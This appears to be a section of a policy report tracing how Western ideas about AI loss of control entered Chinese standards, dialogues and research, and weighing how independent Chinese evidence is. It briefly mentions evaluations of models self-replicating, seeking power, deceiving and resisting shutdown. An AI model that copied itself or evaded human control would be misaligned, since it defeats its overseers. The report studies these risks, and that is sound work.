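The Safe AI Forum published the latest joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on 24 November 2026. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore how each country could check that the other was keeping its safety promises. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that the methods vary in maturity. The twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, Chinese scholars of international relations, and Sören Mindermann, who was scientific adviser to Bengio on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

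Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, so it can't be a Chinese check on a Western idea. It could still lead to better evidence, because a country that let the other verify its claims would be taking a bigger risk than one that signed a statement.

Some of these groups have no Western convener. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run body, produced *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Its writing group included Yang Yaodong of Peking University, whose team studied why safety training wears off, and staff from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tencent and MiniMax. They worked with academics from Britain, Germany and Russia and with Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Few of the foreign contributors came from the Western frontier safety field, so the text is a little more independent of that field than the IDAIS statements are.

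Most Chinese safety researchers probably have no such personal ties. Concordia AI counted only eight dialogues on AI between Chinese and Western participants from 2022 to May 2024, and only two focused on frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, so the dialogues can't have included everyone who wrote the hundreds of technical papers.

### Joint research outside the safety field

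Scientific contact between China and the West goes far beyond safety. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) looked at two state-backed institutions, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab. They have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The Shanghai institute acknowledged money from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

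This has little direct bearing on who pays for Chinese safety research. The investigation was about surveillance technology, such as software that recognises people by how they walk, and the Shanghai institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foundation that paid for the research campaigns against authoritarian governments, which is a reason to read the conclusions carefully.

Western public money can support Chinese research without any grant to a Chinese institution. An American co-author may have a grant, which the joint paper acknowledges, and the Chinese laboratory shares in the results. The Chinese study of toxic proteins had co-authors at Stanford and Princeton, so it could have benefited in this way. Lists of grants to Chinese institutions would not include this support.

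Western organisations can also depend on Chinese partners. The investigation found that only two of the about 30 AI ethics centres it reviewed had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. The others' silence may have had nothing to do with China, since many academic centres condemn nobody. But an institute that needs Chinese partners has a reason to avoid quarrels with them, and Western safety groups that want to keep meeting Chinese scientists have a similar reason.

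### How loss of control reached Chinese regulators

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than the safety field. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Bostrom argued at length that this could happen in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and a Chinese translation appeared the next year. The table traces the idea from there into Chinese official documents.

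| Date | In the West or at joint meetings | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing's lecture | |
| 2014–15 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Chinese translation |
| Late 2010s | | Some technical experts are worrying about catastrophic risks by this time |
| 2019 | | Principles led by Fu Ying call for AI to be safe and controllable |
| 2021 | | Science ministry's expert committee wants AI always under human control |
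| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes tests of whether GPT-4 can copy itself | |
| June 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists discuss frontier risks in Beijing | |
| October 2023 | IDAIS statement from Ditchley Park | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | CAICT warns of catastrophic results from loss of control |
| February 2024 | | TC260's generative AI standard mentions deception and self-replication |
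| March 2024 | IDAIS red lines, signed in Beijing | |
| September 2024 | | First AI Safety Governance Framework describes an AI that competes with humans for control |

The meetings look like the obvious route, but the dates don't fit well. CAICT's report came out within weeks of the Ditchley Park and Bletchley meetings, and its authors may well have started writing before either. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had named four dangers a month before the scientists met in Beijing: deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. All four are close to red lines that the scientists then drew. (The standard called them long-term risks and set no concrete measures against them.)

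The scenario in TC260's September 2024 framework closely matches dangers that OpenAI had described in 2023. That year, a team that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and gather resources, and OpenAI's document reporting the tests also discussed power-seeking. TC260 probably learned of these dangers by reading about them.

The framework also mentions self-awareness, which was less prominent in Western lists of dangers but had a precedent in China. By May 2024, a safety benchmark from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance was testing models for appeals for rights and hostility to humanity as signs of "consciousness". The drafters seem to have taken most of the scenario from Western work and added a worry that was already circulating in China.

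### Borrowed words and altered proposals

Some safety terms spread to Chinese companies faster than the research behind them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Tencent discussed superalignment in a report about six months later. By May 2024, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had said he was working on it, but the company had published no research on the subject.

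Chinese experts sometimes changed the ideas they adopted. In October 2023, IDAIS and an early version of the *Science* article called for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety. Hardly anyone in China had discussed a minimum share before then. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang HongJiang both signed that call, but *The State of AI Safety in China* includes them among experts whose own figures ranged from 10% to 20%, so they had apparently accepted the idea of a minimum but favoured a lower one.

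Ideas also went back and forth. The Ditchley Park statement described AI safety as a global public good. Xue Lan then led several Chinese institutions in drafting a report on that idea, published in July 2024, and the IDAIS meeting in Venice made it the theme of its statement two months later, by which point it is hard to say whose idea it was.

The American government also raised AI risk with China, with no philanthropist involved. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant from the Biden administration recalls pushing hard to get the subject onto the two presidents' agenda and meeting "essentially a cold shoulder". By this account, China changed its approach after it realised that the world expected the two countries to lead and that talking had little downside. This is one side's recollection, but it suggests that being persuaded of the danger wasn't China's main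 reason for changing.

### Concerns that began in China

China's main home-grown worry about AI is control of information. Singer and colleagues find that its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on deepfakes and 2023 rules on generative AI all reflected the Party's wish to protect the information environment it manages. This worry has kept growing alongside newer ones. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements were increasingly built into technical standards for generative AI.

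Chinese technology policy already used "secure and controllable" to describe equipment that foreign suppliers couldn't tamper with or cut off. When Fu Ying called for AI to be controllable in her 2019 principles, the word would have been familiar even to officials who didn't know Bostrom's work. "AI must be controllable" could therefore mean that operators can switch a system off, that the Party can decide what it says, or that the US government can't interfere with it.

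It is hard to tell whether the early Chinese calls for human control arose independently. They came before IDAIS, Bletchley and the extinction statement, so none of those can explain them. But Bostrom's book was already available in Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute had published AI principles in 2017 that included human control. The scientists who worried about this in the late 2010s could have thought of it themselves or got it from a book or film.

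Gao Wen, the Peking University computer scientist, isn't on the lists of IDAIS signatories and thinks human-level AI is far off, but in late 2023 he warned in two Party newspapers that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity". He had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018. Around the same time as Gao's warnings, an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission wrote that losing control of AI could be an existential risk, in an article mostly about political and military security.

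Neither man needed a Western organiser to reach his audience, and Gao probably wasn't repeating a standard Western position, since he had doubts about timing. Still, both wrote within a few months of the 2023 extinction statement, which newspapers around the world had covered. Their warnings show that concern extends beyond the IDAIS circle, but it may not have arisen separately.

Domestic worries can count as independent evidence only for the dangers they are about. A censor who fears an uncontrollable chatbot has correctly noticed that these systems are hard to control, which is relevant, but hasn't examined whether one could copy itself onto other machines and resist being switched off.

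### Concordia AI as witness and participant

Much of the English-language evidence about China comes from Concordia AI, which takes part in nearly everything it describes. Its involvement includes Tse's IDAIS signature, a place in TC260's working group and its own model tests. By May 2024 it had also become deputy chief expert of the safety committee at the industry alliance that later organised the Chinese pledge. AI Frontiers describes the tests that accompanied Concordia's joint risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory as building on "global best practices". The China AI Safety and Development Association is the only major part of the record in which Concordia has no known formal role.

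Concordia AI also helped create some of the interest it measures, so some of the papers in its database may exist partly because of it. It lists building up technical AI safety research in China as one of its three main areas of work. It co-hosted the Beijing forum on frontier risks in June 2023 and organised what it calls the first AI safety and alignment fellowship in China.

Concordia AI's account has reached many of the Westerners who discuss China. Tse gave its 2023 report to other attendees at the Bletchley summit, and Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. When several of them say that Chinese concern about AI risk is growing, they may all have heard it from Concordia AI.

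Other observers aren't entirely separate either. Scott Singer, who analysed the Chinese association and the company pledges, was in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with Ng. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese documents for ChinAI, co-wrote the new verification paper. These ties don't suggest that they are wrong. Few people both read Chinese and follow AI safety closely, so they were likely to end up working together.

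Concordia AI has reported many findings that don't suit its cause. In 2024 it wrote that Chinese industry associations mostly cared about content and data security, and that three leading developers had disclosed no tests for frontier risks. Its judgements, such as its view that a consensus is growing, warrant more caution than its summaries of public documents.

### If Chinese researchers checked the ideas

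Someone who takes the Chinese record seriously could accept all these links and reply that they don't matter as long as the Chinese side checked the ideas and could have rejected them. Scientists get most of their ideas from other people, and nobody dismisses a British replication of a German experiment because the British team had read the German paper.

The reply works well for claims about today's models, such as the Shanghai results on self-replication and Moonshot's measurements of its own model's hacking ability. If a Western argument prompted either test, that doesn't change the result.

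CAICT did a different kind of checking when it ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority, as AI Safety in China reported. CAICT borrowed the idea but ranked it differently than the source did, so it certainly wasn't just copying.

The reply is much weaker for the claim that a future AI system could permanently escape human control, because a Chinese scientist can only check it by going over the same arguments as everyone else. Some claims that could have been tested also went unchecked. TC260's 2026 framework took its examples of misbehaving models from industry reports, although Chinese laboratories could have tried to reproduce them first.

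### How dependent each part of the record is

The ratings below are judgements about who was mainly responsible for each element. "Mixed" means that Chinese and foreign contributions were both substantial.

| Part of the record | Convenor | Money | Authorship | Origin of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statements | Mixed: Western organiser, conveners from both sides | Western, as far as known | Mixed | Mostly Western |
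| Seoul commitments | Foreign: British and South Korean governments | Companies bear their own costs | Foreign, as far as known | Western |
| AIIA commitments | Chinese | Chinese, presumably | Chinese | Mostly Western, without the focus on thresholds |
| CnAISDA | Chinese | Chinese, through its members | Chinese | Mixed: British and American model, Chinese structure |
| TC260 frameworks | Chinese | Chinese state | Chinese | Mixed: Western risk scenarios, Chinese political concerns |
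| Safety research | Chinese | Mostly Chinese | Mostly Chinese, with some Western co-authors | Mostly Western questions |
| CAICT's model tests | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Mixed |
| Concordia AI's model tests | Chinese, with Western ties | DeepSeek for one assessment, otherwise undisclosed | Concordia AI | Mostly Western benchmarks |

New disclosures could change the money column, for example by showing that Concordia AI or a university group had a large Western grant. Changing the last column would be harder, because someone would have to find a severe AI risk that Chinese researchers described before the Western field did. A database built around the Western field's categories is poorly suited to finding one.
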